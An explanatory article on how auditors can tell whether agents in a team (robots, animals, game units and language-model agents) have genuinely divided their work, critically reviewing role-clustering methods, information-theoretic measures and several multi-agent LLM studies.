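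If all four robots swap jobs halfway through the shift, robot A fetches 90% of the time before the swap and 10% after it, which averages 50% over the shift. The other robots also average 50%, so a robot's letter gives no information about whether it is fetching. The index is therefore 0 for the whole shift, although it is still 0.53 within each half.

A score of 0 for the shift could therefore come from a team that picks jobs at random or from a team that divides the jobs and swaps them once, halfway through. If the swap comes three quarters of the way through instead, A fetches 70% of the time overall and the index is 0.12. An auditor should compute the index for several window lengths and report the results together. A value that rises as the window shrinks suggests that the robots have been trading jobs.

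Very short windows create the opposite error. If a window contains just one job per robot, the robot's letter always determines the job, and the index is 1 whenever both kinds of job occur. If the robots chose by tossing a coin, 14 out of 16 such windows would still have an index of 1. One remedy is to shuffle the job labels in the log many times, recompute the index each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the real one. *Division of labor as a bipartite network* (2017) applies the same principle to insect societies, with indices that measure how far the workers' behaviour departs from random task choice.

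The observation window affected measured specialisation in a study of bumble bees. Crall, Gravish and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, tagged 1,717 workers in 19 colonies and tracked them day and night for up to two weeks. Software sorted their behaviour into foraging, nursing, patrolling and inactivity. Including the hours from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. significantly lowered the specialisation scores. Similarly, a warehouse log that stops when the human staff go home could make the robots look more specialised than they are.

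### Which index, and whose behaviour?

Published values of the index aren't always comparable, because researchers divide the mutual information by different quantities. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, uses three indices. The first divides by the entropy of the tasks and measures how well the individual predicts the task. The second measures how well the task predicts the individual, and the third is an overall figure.

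In *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, a study of cichlid fish, Ramesh and Taborsky (2026) divide by the geometric mean of the two entropies, which is $\sqrt{H(R)H(T)}$ in the warehouse notation. With four equally busy robots, $H(R)$ is 2 bits, so this divisor lowers the warehouse index from 0.53 to 0.38. Even a perfect division of labour would score only 0.71, because knowing that a job was fetching still leaves two candidate robots. With either divisor, the index is undefined if every robot did the same job, and an auditor shouldn't report it as 0.

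The fish study also shows why the choice of unit matters. Ramesh and Taborsky gave eleven groups of ten fish two tasks at once, digging sand out of a shelter and driving off an egg predator. They could not tell fish of similar size apart on video, so they treated the breeding male, the breeding female and three size classes of helper as the units. They acknowledge that they could have missed specialists within a size class. The same would happen in the warehouse if the log recorded only "north pair" and "south pair", each with one robot that fetches and one that clears. The index would be 0 even though the robots in each pair divided the labour perfectly.

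Units rarely switched tasks within a 15-minute trial, doing so in 15 of 165 cases. Ramesh and Taborsky ran three trials per group, at least a week apart, and measured consistency between them with a statistic that equals 1 when each unit behaves the same way every time. It averaged 0.18 for digging and 0.10 for defence. A single video would have suggested a stable arrangement, but the repeat trials gave little basis for predicting which unit would dig next time. Activity was low, and no unit did either task in 7 of the 33 trials, so the low consistency is uncertain. The results still show why an auditor needs records from separate occasions before calling a pattern a role.

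### Choosing features

Many logs do not record agents' roles. They contain positions, speeds and button presses, so the auditor has to infer roles by clustering the records. Clustering can only separate records that differ in the chosen features.

Silva and Chernova (2019), in *Unsupervised Role Discovery Using Temporal Observations of Agents*, presented an early method for inferring agents' roles from observation alone. They used two datasets. The first was a soccer match with eight players a side, cut into one-second clips. They described each player by five numbers: the distances to the two goals and to the ball, and the numbers of teammates and opponents within ten metres. They left out the player's coordinates so that the method could not simply sort players by where they stood. The second dataset came from replays of the video game *StarCraft: Brood War*, cut into clips of about eight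 seconds. They left out each unit's type and labels such as "attacking", which would have made the answer trivial.

Leaving out position makes it easier to compare roles across sites, but it can remove useful information. When Crall and colleagues removed foragers from five bee colonies, the remaining workers partly made up for the loss, and a worker's usual location in the nest helped predict whether it would start foraging. An auditor who wants to know which robot will take over when A breaks down should therefore include position as a feature.

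Clustering can also group agents by gaps in their records. Silva and Chernova replaced missing values with −1, including those of units that died during a clip. When they clustered the unprocessed StarCraft clips, the groups separated living units from dead ones. In the warehouse, a robot with a faulty sensor could be assigned its own role for the same reason.

Choosing features by hand doesn't establish which differences matter. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction to determine which ones do. It studies a team of three language-model agents that share one underlying model and take turns searching documents to answer questions that require several facts. After each turn, the program records 30 numbers about the agent and its team up to that point. These include how often the agent has searched, answered and sent messages, how long its messages were, how far the episode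 has progressed and how often its searches found relevant evidence. The record excludes the wording of the question and the documents.

A small network, the encoder, turns the 30 numbers into an embedding. Liu and colleagues train it to predict three things from that embedding: the same agent's next action, whether the agent will later find or use relevant evidence, and the team's final reward. The training loss is

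$$\mathcal L_{\text{role}}=\mathrm{CE}(\hat a,a^{+})+\mathrm{BCE}(\hat v,v)+0.5\,(\hat R-R)^2.$$

Here $a^{+}$ is the agent's next action, $v$ is 1 if the agent later finds or uses evidence and 0 if not, and $R$ is the final reward. Hats mark the network's predictions, and CE and BCE are standard penalties for wrong predictions about categories and yes-or-no outcomes, respectively. Future events serve only as targets, so the embedding for turn 3 uses nothing from turn 4. R3DM also tied roles to the future, but by changing how the agents learned, whereas the ExRole encoder works on a finished log.

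As a result, two agents that write messages of very different lengths can share a group if length doesn't help predict what happens next. But the encoder learns from the team's reward, which encourages it to separate successful episodes from failed ones, so an auditor can't treat a link between one of its groups and success as an independent finding.

### How many groups?

The clustering method *k*-means starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats both steps until the groups barely change. It returns as many groups as the auditor asks for, even if the records form one continuous spread, so the auditor needs a separate criterion for choosing the number.

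Silva and Chernova used the Davies–Bouldin index:

$$\mathrm{DBI}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq k}\frac{S_k+S_j}{M_{kj}}.$$

$S_k$ is the average distance of the records in group *k* from its centre, and $M_{kj}$ is the distance between the centres of groups *k* and *j*. For each group, the formula uses the neighbour that is hardest to distinguish from it, and lower scores mean tighter, better-separated groups. Two groups, each with an average spread of 1, score 0.5 if their centres are 4 apart and 1 if they are 2 apart. Since the score depends on the distances in a particular embedding, researchers can use it to compare a division into three groups with a division into four in the same embedding, but not to show that one embedding is better than another.

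They tried two to ten groups with several ways of preparing the soccer clips. Some versions clustered the raw features. Others first compressed each clip with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a short summary. One autoencoder flattened the clip into a single list, and the other, called an LSTM, processed it step by step. The versions marked "tuned" also adjusted the network to sharpen the groups.

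| Preparation of the clips | Groups | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Single moments, raw | 2 | 87.3% |
| One-second clips, raw | 2 | 88.6% |
| Flattened summary | 5 | 69.3% |
| Flattened summary, tuned | 7 | 56.8% |
| Step-by-step summary | 4 | 77.1% |
| Step-by-step summary, tuned | 4 | 71.0% |

Continuity is the share of time steps at which a player keeps the same label. Silva and Chernova wanted it to be high, because labels that change often probably describe single actions. But high continuity isn't enough to settle the number of groups, since a method that puts everyone in one group scores 100%. The two-group results had the highest continuity but only showed which half of the pitch a player was in. Silva and Chernova preferred the four groups from the step-by-step summaries. After watching the labelled match, they named these groups attacker, defender, midfielder and defensive midfielder.

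The same match therefore yielded two, four, five or seven roles, depending on choices made before anyone examined individual players. Even in the preferred version, a player's label changed at 23% of time steps, so it lasted a little over four steps on average. That is very short for a role, so "midfielder" here describes a brief phase of play more than a position a player holds throughout a match.

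To choose the number of groups, Liu and colleagues combined the silhouette score, which is high if records lie much closer to their own group than to the next nearest, with a measure of how well the groups agreed when *k*-means started from different random points. The agreement measure had a weight of 0.2. For questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, they searched from two to four groups and chose four. For MuSiQue, the other main benchmark, they fixed the number at three because the team had three agents. Four or five groups separated the MuSiQue records slightly better, and they describe three as a compact choice that suits the team, not as the single best division.

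A system that needs one role per agent can reasonably use a rule that gives each agent its own fixed role, but an auditor can't, because the audit should establish whether roles are divided that way. In a team of three, two agents may share a role, or one may move between several.

### Fresh records before names

To test whether groups are stable, the auditor can cluster Monday's log, then assign each of Thursday's records to the nearest of Monday's cluster centres, using Monday's feature scaling. The auditor then clusters Thursday's log from scratch and compares the two groupings of Thursday's records. If they largely agree, Monday's groups also appear in data that wasn't used to create them. If they don't, the groups may be specific to Monday's log.

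The published stability check for ExRole is less demanding. Liu and colleagues repeated the process three times on the same 323 MuSiQue records, with different random starts. The agreement score, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance, ranged from 0.61 to 0.85. This agreement is moderately good, but the check measures only how much the result depends on the random start. It does not test whether the same roles would appear in new episodes.

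The 323 records also provide little evidence about individual agents. They come from 64 episodes, which average about five turns and have at most six. Three agents speak in rotation, so none has more than two turns in an episode. The features include the point reached in the episode, so a group could easily represent a stage of the work rather than an agent's role. An early turn will look like research and a late one like checking, whichever agent takes it.

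Silva and Chernova trained their system on 100 StarCraft replays and evaluated it on 225 others by predicting which side would win. For each army, they calculated the share of units in each role and gave these shares to a simple classifier, which compares a game with the most similar games it has seen. Role shares predicted the winner significantly better than the full data about every unit did. Silva and Chernova suspect that the full data contained too much noise for a classifier with only about 200 games to learn from. The result shows that the groups hold useful information about the state of the game, but not that "defender" or any other name is right, because the classifier would do equally well if the groups were only numbered.

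Liu and colleagues make this distinction themselves, calling role names interpretations of behavioural clusters. Their program uses fixed rules to name each cluster Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier or Analyst. Frequent early searching that finds evidence favours Researcher, and late answers supported by evidence favour Verifier. Because the rules are fixed, anyone with the same clusters will get the same names. But the program also gives each cluster a different name where possible, so two nearly identical clusters can be named Researcher and Analyst, and one cluster's scores can change another's name.

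In an audit, it is safer to publish the numbers with the name, as in "Group 2 (clearing): 88% of time in the aisles, 31 boxes moved per hour", so that other readers have something to check. The auditor can also ask a colleague to describe unlabelled clips from each group. If the descriptions of two groups are interchangeable, the names imply a difference that people can't see.

### Putting inferred roles back into a team

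Liu and colleagues then turned each group into a short role description, gave one to each agent as an instruction, and trained the team further. On 200 MuSiQue questions, a version of this team answered 31.5% exactly right, compared with 20.0% for a team without roles and 13.0% for one with hand-written roles. Shuffling the inferred roles lowered the score to 8.5%.

A further test weakens the comparison as evidence that the inferred roles are real. Liu and colleagues trained four matched versions of the team, which differed in whether they used the inferred roles and whether they gave credit for individual turns. The version with both scored 30.0%, and the version with neither scored 29.0%, a difference of two questions. Each version had only one training run. On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, the two ExRole versions, which used inferred roles, scored 30.0% and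 30.5%, while the version without roles scored 33.5%.

The roles clearly affected the agents' behaviour. Liu and colleagues varied which agent held each role and the speaking order across 3,600 episodes. The Researcher searched in 96.6% of its turns, the Analyst in 85.8% and the Verifier in 61.3%. Knowing the role reduced the error in predicting an agent's next action by about 19%, even for someone who already knew the agent and the stage. Different agents in the same role behaved almost identically.

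By then, however, the agents had received their roles as written instructions, so the roles were no longer emergent. The experiment shows that the trained model follows those instructions whichever agent gets them, but not that the original agents had such roles before anyone described them. An operator who relabels a team this way also changes what a later audit measures, so the log should record the date of the change.

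### Similar behaviour, different functions

In *GRDC*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Gao, Liang and colleagues object to grouping agents by behaviour at all. They argue that cooperation makes agents behave alike, and that existing methods reason in the wrong direction, from similar behaviour to a shared function. In their example, a StarCraft battle, Zealots 1 and 3 act similarly but do not work together, and the same is true of Zealots 2 and 4. A method that compares actions would wrongly give each pair a shared role. Gao and colleagues don't measure how often such errors occur.

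In the warehouse, too, clustering robots by speed and jobs completed groups robot D with a robot that has a flat battery, because both stand still for most of the shift. But A and B depend on where D stands, while no robot depends on the one with the flat battery.

Gao and colleagues respond by including an agent's relations in its description. At each step, the agent's network summarises its own history as a list of numbers, $h_i$. It then builds an *interaction graph*, a set of weighted links to other agents. Two agents can have a link only if at least one can see the other. The weights $\omega_{ij}$ come from attention, the same mechanism that Hong used to read which teammates an agent takes into account. The network combines the neighbours' histories in those proportions and attaches the result to the agent's own:

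$$x_i=\sum_{j}\omega_{ij}W_Vh_j,\qquad z_i=[\,h_i\,\|\,x_i\,].$$

$W_V$ is a learned weight matrix, and the double bar joins two lists end to end. The program compares $z_i$ with learned *prototypes*, one list of numbers for each role, and the closer a prototype is to $z_i$, the more likely the agent is to take that role. Agents exchange messages only with others in the same role. Two agents with similar histories can now have different roles because their neighbours differ.

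GRDC had the highest win rate on eight of nine SMACv2 maps. In a chase game called Predator Prey, Gao and colleagues removed the graph and let each agent choose a role from its own history alone. The agents then did worse than agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method without roles. The graph clearly improves these agents' performance, but that doesn't prove that the role labels describe the agents' functions correctly.

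The role labels may group agents that work together rather than agents that perform the same function. In Predator Prey, predators in the same area, often chasing the same prey, received the same role. In a navigation task, agents next to each other shared a role. Members of such a group can do quite different things for it.

The experiments also do not settle whether cooperation comes before similarity. In one battle, agents 7, 8 and 9 shared a role and mostly attacked the same three enemies, which Gao and colleagues take as support for their view. But agents in the same role also share messages, and messages from the same teammates could make their choices similar regardless of what first put them in that role.

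The main difficulty for an auditor with only logs is that they don't contain the weights of the interaction graph, which exists inside the agents' networks. A rough substitute is to count who reacts to whom. Ramesh and Taborsky did this with their fish by looking for cases where one fish began a task within five seconds of another finishing a bout of work. They found 169 such cases between different size classes, and in 82% of them the second fish did the same task as the first. They interpret this as contagion, in which seeing a task makes a fish more likely to take it up.

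They compared the 82% with an even chance, which is too low a baseline. In a trial where nine bouts in ten are digging, two bouts picked at random match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An auditor who counts reactions should compare their rate with the rate expected from the mix of tasks in the same period. In the warehouse, the auditor would check whether A turns left at the crossing more often when D stands on the right than at equally busy times when D is elsewhere.

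A link of this kind would distinguish D from the robot with the flat battery. It would not show how much the team needs D, because A and B might manage just as well by reacting to a painted line or to each other. If D has stood at the crossing on every recorded shift, the log has no examples of the team working without D there, and changing the window, features or clusters cannot supply them.

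## Finding out whether language-model agents have divided their work

An auditor of a language-model team should establish that the agents have divided their work before trying to interpret the division. Clustering returns groups whether or not the work is divided, and a language model required to name an agent's role will nearly always produce a name.

Researchers disagree about whether language-model agents divide their work. Some report lasting specialists among agents that nobody gave a role, while others report agents that all do the same work or take up a new role for every task. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted as a role, which ranges from a name or a style of talk to a statistical dependence between agents' moves.

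### Do the agents do different work?

The clearest evidence of whether agents have divided their work is what each one produces. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, one language model filled three roles, Planner, Executor and Reviewer, which took turns working on competition mathematics problems. For comparison, the researchers removed the role instructions, leaving three copies that shared a prompt and differed only by slot number. Each agent took one turn per cycle. The researchers then measured *functional collapse*, the share of first cycles in which all three agents stated a final answer of their own, and so acted as three solvers in sequence.

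An agent could state an answer without having worked it out, so the researchers also checked whether the Planner and the Executor computed the same things. They collected the numbers in each agent's message and divided how many the two messages shared by how many distinct numbers appeared in total. If the Planner writes 3, 12 and 36 and the Executor writes 12, 36 and 48, they share two of four distinct numbers, an overlap of 0.5. Any two mathematics messages share a few numbers by chance, so the researchers subtracted the overlap between messages about different problems.

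| Model | Collapse with roles | Collapse without roles | Extra overlap with roles | Extra overlap without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.159 | 0.449 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.120 | 0.846 | 0.167 | not interpretable |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.872 | 0.145 | 0.432 |

The missing entry comes from a logging defect. The program kept a model's hidden reasoning only when the visible message was empty, so 75.7% of the messages gpt-oss-120b wrote without roles lack their derivation. The defect does not invalidate the collapse measure, because the earlier figures of 0.821 without roles and 0.118 with them come only from cycles with no affected message, and they are close to those in the table. But it makes the overlap test unreliable, because two messages reduced to the same boxed answer overlap completely, whether or not both agents did the work.

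The prompts also limit what the experiment shows about emergent roles. The prompt without roles ended with a request for every agent's current best answer, while under the role prompt the Planner was not allowed to give one. The agents did not divide the work when they all received the same request, but the experiment does not show whether they would divide it if they were free to choose what to do.

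Without the division of roles, the teams' first answers were at least as accurate. The accuracy of the first submitted answer was the same in both teams with gemma-4-31B, and about five percentage points higher without roles with gpt-oss-120b. The roles mattered after a mistake. An evaluator that knew the correct answer returned a verdict and a hint, but only when the third agent approved a submission. On problems that gemma-4-31B first got wrong, the team with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average and the team without them submitted 3.20. When the team kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, the share of these problems that it went on to solve rose from 0.198 to 0.613. That was a single run on 400 problems, but the effect is large. The third agent's declared role was to review, but its functional role included controlling how often the team found out that its answer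 was wrong.

### Judges that can guess the condition

Counting answers works in mathematics, but in open-ended work someone has to read the messages and decide what each agent was doing. Researchers increasingly use another language model for this.

*Beyond Division of Labor* used a model judge with a fixed set of questions to assess whether agents had divided the work in the first cycles of 171 sampled runs. The judge found a division of labour in every cycle with roles, but none in 86% to 100% of cycles without roles, depending on the model. It was not shown whether the answers were right, but it could infer which prompts the team had received, because the two conditions still looked different after the researchers renamed the role words in the transcripts.

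This means the judge's verdict provides almost no independent support. A judge that ignored the work and only recognised the condition would report no division in 0% of one group and 100% of the other, and this judge's results were close to that. Its repeated judgments agreed on about 95% of items, but a consistent bias would also produce such agreement. There is some sign that the judge read the content, because it still found no division in 7% to 19% of cycles under a third set of prompts, which enforced the roles through fixed message formats. The researchers do not rest their claim on the judge, and the answer counts do not depend on it.

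An auditor can measure this kind of bias by adding role labels to a role-free transcript. If the judge's verdict changes, the judge is responding to the labels.

El Kandoussi's group-chat study relies much more on model judges, because its behavioural profiles consist of the judges' codes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each coded all 13,786 messages, and El Kandoussi kept only the codes that both assigned. The judges' agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was highest for small talk (0.94) and lowest for agreeing (0.70) and leading (0.71), the traits closest to a role in a team.

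A human reader then coded 609 of the messages and found that the judges had misapplied one code. It was meant for messages in which an agent covered for a crashed teammate, but the judges had applied it to messages that merely tagged everyone in the chat. El Kandoussi filtered these out, and the human and Gemini then agreed at 0.73. Agreement between two judges could not have ruled out this kind of mistake, because the same surface feature can cause both to make it.

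El Kandoussi deliberately included a crashed teammate, a model that the hosting company had withdrawn, so every call to it returned a shutdown notice that the whole group could see. After the filtering, the 21 baseline runs contained 13 responses to its absence. In eight of them an agent only remarked on the absence, in two an agent took over tasks, and in three an agent redistributed them. Removing an agent is the right way to look for functional roles, but this one had never contributed anything. The responses therefore show that the other agents noticed a listed member was missing, but not that they replaced work the team had been relying on.

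The prompt affected the profiles as much as the choice of models did. When the agents saw one another's real model names instead of neutral ones such as "Agent-A", the average similarity between their profiles rose from 0.56 to 0.77, as all of them talked more about technical matters and led or agreed less often. With an empty system prompt it rose to 0.89, which made the seven different models as similar as copies of one model. The judges could see some of these changes in the messages, where agents referred to "DeepSeek R1" by name, so the comparison between real and neutral names is open to the same doubt as the mathematics judge.

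### Names that last for one task

Declared roles are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret. The agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* coined about five thousand role names because they chose their roles again for each task. A name may still accurately describe what the agent does on that task. An auditor could test this by removing the names from eight contributions and asking a reader to match them up. Random guessing gets one match right on average, so a reader who regularly gets six or more right has shown that the names carry information about the agents' work on that task.

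Agents in the study could announce that they would sit a task out, and in groups of 256 about 45% did so. This declaration is easy to verify because the log shows whether an agent that abstained contributed anything.

The study nevertheless reports that self-organised teams did better. The comparison used four ways of organising a team:

- Under *Coordinator*, one agent assigns every role and the others work in parallel.
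- Under *Sequential*, agents work in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or abstains.
- Under *Broadcast*, all agents announce their intended roles at once and then decide.
- Under *Shared*, all agents choose at once, with access to a history of roles from earlier tasks.

With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than Coordinator's 0.767. With two other models, Sequential scored about 12% higher. A separate language model rated the results for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, so the scores measure the quality of the results as rated by that model, not which agent did what.

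Sequential agents choose their own roles, but they also see finished work, which Coordinator's parallel workers do not, so Sequential's gain doesn't show that choosing roles helps. In a pilot with eight agents, Broadcast and Shared also let agents choose their roles, but they scored 0.510 and 0.503, compared with 0.640 for Coordinator and 0.724 for Sequential. The study attributes Sequential's success to the completed outputs that agents could read. Testing a team that works in sequence with assigned roles would separate the two explanations.

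Choosing their own roles also helped only some models. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with self-chosen roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574).

### A specialisation score that generalists can reach

The highest figures for stable specialisation come from a simulated village. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 18 language-model agents over 30 rounds. Twelve of the agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. In every round the agents discussed their plans, divided their labour among three resources without being assigned jobs, pooled what they produced and shared it out. The "lock-in" score levelled off at 0.972 when the groups had the same mix of skills and at 0.985 when each group was strong in a different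 resource.

Lock-in is a cosine similarity, calculated for each agent and then averaged. In the version that Ji and colleagues give when they justify the measure, it compares how an agent divides its labour with how its skills are divided:

$$\text{lock-in}_i=\frac{\mathbf a_i\cdot\mathbf s_i}{\|\mathbf a_i\|\,\|\mathbf s_i\|}.$$

Here $\mathbf a_i$ lists the share of time agent *i* spends on each of the three resources, and $\mathbf s_i$ lists its skills. In the formal definition, however, the agent's consumption preferences replace $\mathbf a_i$. Neither version compares agents with each other, so neither can detect a division of labour.

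A group can score at or near 1 without dividing its work. If all 18 agents start with equal skills and split their time equally among the three jobs, each agent's labour matches its skills perfectly and the group scores 1. If all 18 instead start with a skill of 2 in each job and spend every round on the same one, their skills after 30 rounds are 32, 2 and 2, and the group scores 0.996.

The rules of the simulation also push the score up. An agent's skill in a job grows by the share of time it spends on that job. If an agent never changes its allocation, its skills after *t* rounds are

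$$\mathbf s_i^{(t)}=\mathbf s_i^{(0)}+t\,\mathbf a_i.$$

The second term soon outweighs the starting skills, so the score approaches 1 for any fixed allocation. The preference version rises the same way for agents that work in proportion to what they want to consume. The rules also reward agents for staying with the same work, because output increases with skill.

The agents may have started with different skills. The settings give each group's skills as 2:2:2 in one condition and as ratios such as 4:1:1 in the other. Each ratio adds up to six, the size of a group, and the program shuffles a pool of skills among the members. This suggests that the ratios count how many members start out skilled in each resource. If so, every group contained specialists in different resources from the first round.

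In a useful control, Ji and colleagues removed the agents' modules for emotion, ethics and social identity. Lock-in was 0.979, compared with 0.971 for the full design, and they conclude that stable specialisation largely comes from the language model. But the control kept the skill rule, which could equally be responsible. Their published comparison also lists identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on four indicators, most of them to three decimal places. The two models' results should not count as separate confirmations until someone has checked the logs.

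A leadership result from the same village has a similar flaw. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how closely others' final allocations followed its proposals, and found that agents who made more proposals had more authority. But an agent that proposes nothing to others scores 0 by definition, so part of the relationship is built into the measure. The labour records would be better evidence of a division, because an auditor could use them to compute the division-of-labour index across agents.

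### Positions in a conversation

Researchers can also look for roles by counting whom each agent addresses, regardless of what it says. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with long-term memory, spending budgets and no assigned tasks. The researchers then mapped the network of mentions and replies in about 10,500 Discord chat messages. The other agents addressed sami, the hub, most often. The connector, liv, addressed others most often, and nyx was on the edge of the network.

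These are behavioural roles, and anyone with the message log can check them by counting the messages again, without a judge. It is less clear how the roles arose. Sami was the first agent in the deployment and nyx ran on the smallest model, a local one, so seniority and ability could explain both positions. The choice of model can't explain everything, because uro ran on the same model as sami and did not become the hub. The network covers the whole deployment, and separate networks for each fortnight would show whether the positions lasted.

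Masumori and colleagues also tested whether the agents became distinct individuals. They turned each agent's messages into embeddings and used the silhouette score to measure how well the agents separated. Separation in the work agents started themselves rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. Separation in the Discord conversation stayed near zero throughout. An auditor who clustered only the chat by content would have concluded that the six agents were interchangeable, even though their own projects showed that one was a composer, one an essayist and one a maker of animations.

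Other changes during the run could also have contributed to the rise, so it does not show the effect of living together alone. In late April the researchers removed default instructions that told the agents they had no goals of their own, and they kept adding memory and planning tools throughout the run. Each agent also rewrote the files that describe its identity, which the program loads every time the agent wakes. Masumori and colleagues call the study observational and treat the dated system changes as markers in time, not as causes.

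Evidence that agents divide their work would be stronger if the agents started out identical. *SwarmWorld*, a 2026 study by Pal, Wang and Buehler, placed initially alike language-model agents in a shared environment. According to *emergent role differentiation*, an entry in Envisioning's online glossary, hundreds of them became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, and individuals moved between these roles as the society's technology matured. According to a separate entry (Envisioning, 2026), a simulator removes the agents and then tests what they have built. This test shows whether the society's products work, but establishing what the caretakers contributed would require removing only the caretakers. Because these accounts are second-hand, the study is worth following up but is not yet evidence that identical agents specialise.

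### Testing for complementarity

Agents can differ without complementing one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game to distinguish complementary differences from other differences. In the main experiments, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

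Agents do badly in this game when they all behave the same way. Suppose four agents aim for 100 and each guesses 20. The total of 80 is too low, so all four add 10. That makes 120, which is too high, so they all go back to 20. If two agents stay at 20 while the other two add 10, the total is exactly 100. Human groups solve the game by developing complementary roles of this kind. In preliminary trials with GPT-4.1, making the model's output more random improved the odds of success, as one would expect if copies of the model need to differ in their behaviour.

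Riedl's method splits up mutual information, the measure behind the division-of-labour index. Take two warehouse robots that approach a crossing and each pick the left or right side at random, and suppose they block each other whenever they pick the same side. Knowing A's choice says nothing about whether they will block each other, and neither does knowing B's. Knowing both settles it. The choices carry one bit of information together and none separately, which information theorists call *synergy*. For agents *i* and *j*, Riedl writes

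$$I(\{X_{i,t},X_{j,t}\};T_{ij,t+\ell})=UI_i+UI_j+Red_{ij}+Syn_{ij}.$$

$X_{i,t}$ is agent *i*'s guess at round *t*, measured as its distance from an equal share of the target, and $T_{ij,t+\ell}$ is the pair of guesses $\ell$ rounds later. The two *UI* terms are information that only one of the agents provides, *Red* is information that either provides alone, and *Syn* is information available only from both together. The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs.

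A second measure asks whether the group's total error $V$ predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do:

$$S=I(V;V')-\big[I(X_1;V')+\cdots+I(X_n;V')\big].$$

Here $V'$ is the total error $\ell$ rounds later, and $X_1$ to $X_n$ are the agents' present guesses. A positive value indicates structure that is not present in any single agent. If ten agents move in lockstep and each predicts the future error as well as the total does, at one bit each, then *S* is 1 − 10 = −9. A negative value does not rule out synergy, however, because a group with some synergy can still score below zero if its agents repeat one another enough. Riedl therefore adds a test of whether three agents together predict the future error better than the best pair among them.

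Games are short, which is a serious problem for such estimates. Riedl sorts guesses into only two categories, but a pair of agents still has four possible present states and four possible next states, which makes 16 combinations. Ten rounds provide only nine transitions to cover them. With so little data, information measures come out too high, so a positive score could be due to chance.

Riedl deals with this by scrambling the data and computing the scores again. One method swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the total the same but removes patterns such as C and D always adjusting while A and B always hold. Another shifts each agent's sequence in time, so that C keeps its habits but no longer moves in step with the others. Scrambled games are as short as real ones and have much the same upward error, so that error does not explain a real score that clearly exceeds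 theirs. Riedl combines the results of many games into one test, which can show that some groups have such structure. An auditor with a single team has to run the comparison on that team's own records.

Synergy alone does not show which agent does what. To find out, Riedl fits a statistical model to the guesses and tests whether giving each agent its own constant improves the fit. An improvement would mean that some agents guess persistently higher or lower than others. These constants are the closest the game comes to individual behavioural roles.

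Riedl compared three prompts. With plain instructions, groups showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment. When each agent also received a persona, with a name, an occupation and personality traits, lasting differences between agents appeared. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what other agents might do, they differed from and complemented one another in pursuit of the target. An auditor who measured only synergy would have found "emergence" under all three prompts, including the one without stable roles. Riedl didn't test the added instruction without personas, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction alone would have been enough.

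Riedl reports that the pattern also holds for Llama-70B and Gemini, but that groups of the much smaller Llama-8B largely fail. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind and summarises the result as performance improving only when agents are both different and integrated.

### Where the differences came from

The results conflict less once each is set beside the kind of role it measured and whatever already distinguished the agents at the start.

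| Study | Evidence for a role | Differences at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Division of Labor*, without roles | Behavioural: who states an answer | Slot number | Almost no division |
| *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* | Declared: names the agents chose | Place in the order, under Sequential | New names for each task |
| El Kandoussi | Behavioural: style of talk, coded by judges | Different models | Distinct profiles, but copies much alike |
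| Ji and colleagues | Behavioural: fit between an agent's own labour and skills | Preferences, families and perhaps skills | High scores that don't compare agents |
| Masumori and colleagues | Behavioural: who addresses whom | Models and starting dates | Hub, connector and outlier |
| Riedl | Behavioural: guesses, alone and jointly | Personas in two of three conditions | Lasting differences with personas |

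Agents differed in lasting ways only where the researchers had made them different, by giving them another model, a persona, a family or an earlier start. Copies with matching prompts stayed alike or showed no stable division of work. Interaction may have enlarged the differences or made them useful, as Riedl's added instruction seems to have done, but none of these experiments shows that interaction created lasting roles among agents that started out alike. *SwarmWorld* would be the exception if the original data support the glossary's account.

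Memory probably explains much of the contrast between the short-lived names and the OpenLife agents. An agent that starts each task afresh has no past role to return to, while sami started each time with files that described who it was. Nobody has tested this by running the same team with and without memory. Most of the evidence also concerns declared or behavioural roles. The closest thing to a test of functional roles is the run that overrode the Reviewer, but the prompt had assigned that role.

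When one of several supposedly identical agents keeps a stable role, an auditor has reason to look for a difference in the set-up before concluding that the team organised itself. Speaking order is a good place to start, because an agent that always speaks first will always look like a planner. If that agent stops planning when it speaks last, its role came from its position in the speaking order.

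## Reading roles from the hidden states of language models

An auditor who can open a language model's network can also look for roles in its hidden states, the thousands of numbers it computes for each piece of text. Unlike ROMA, in which Wang and colleagues set aside a specific place for roles, a language model has no designated place for them. If it keeps track of an agent's role, the auditor has to find where among those numbers the information is.

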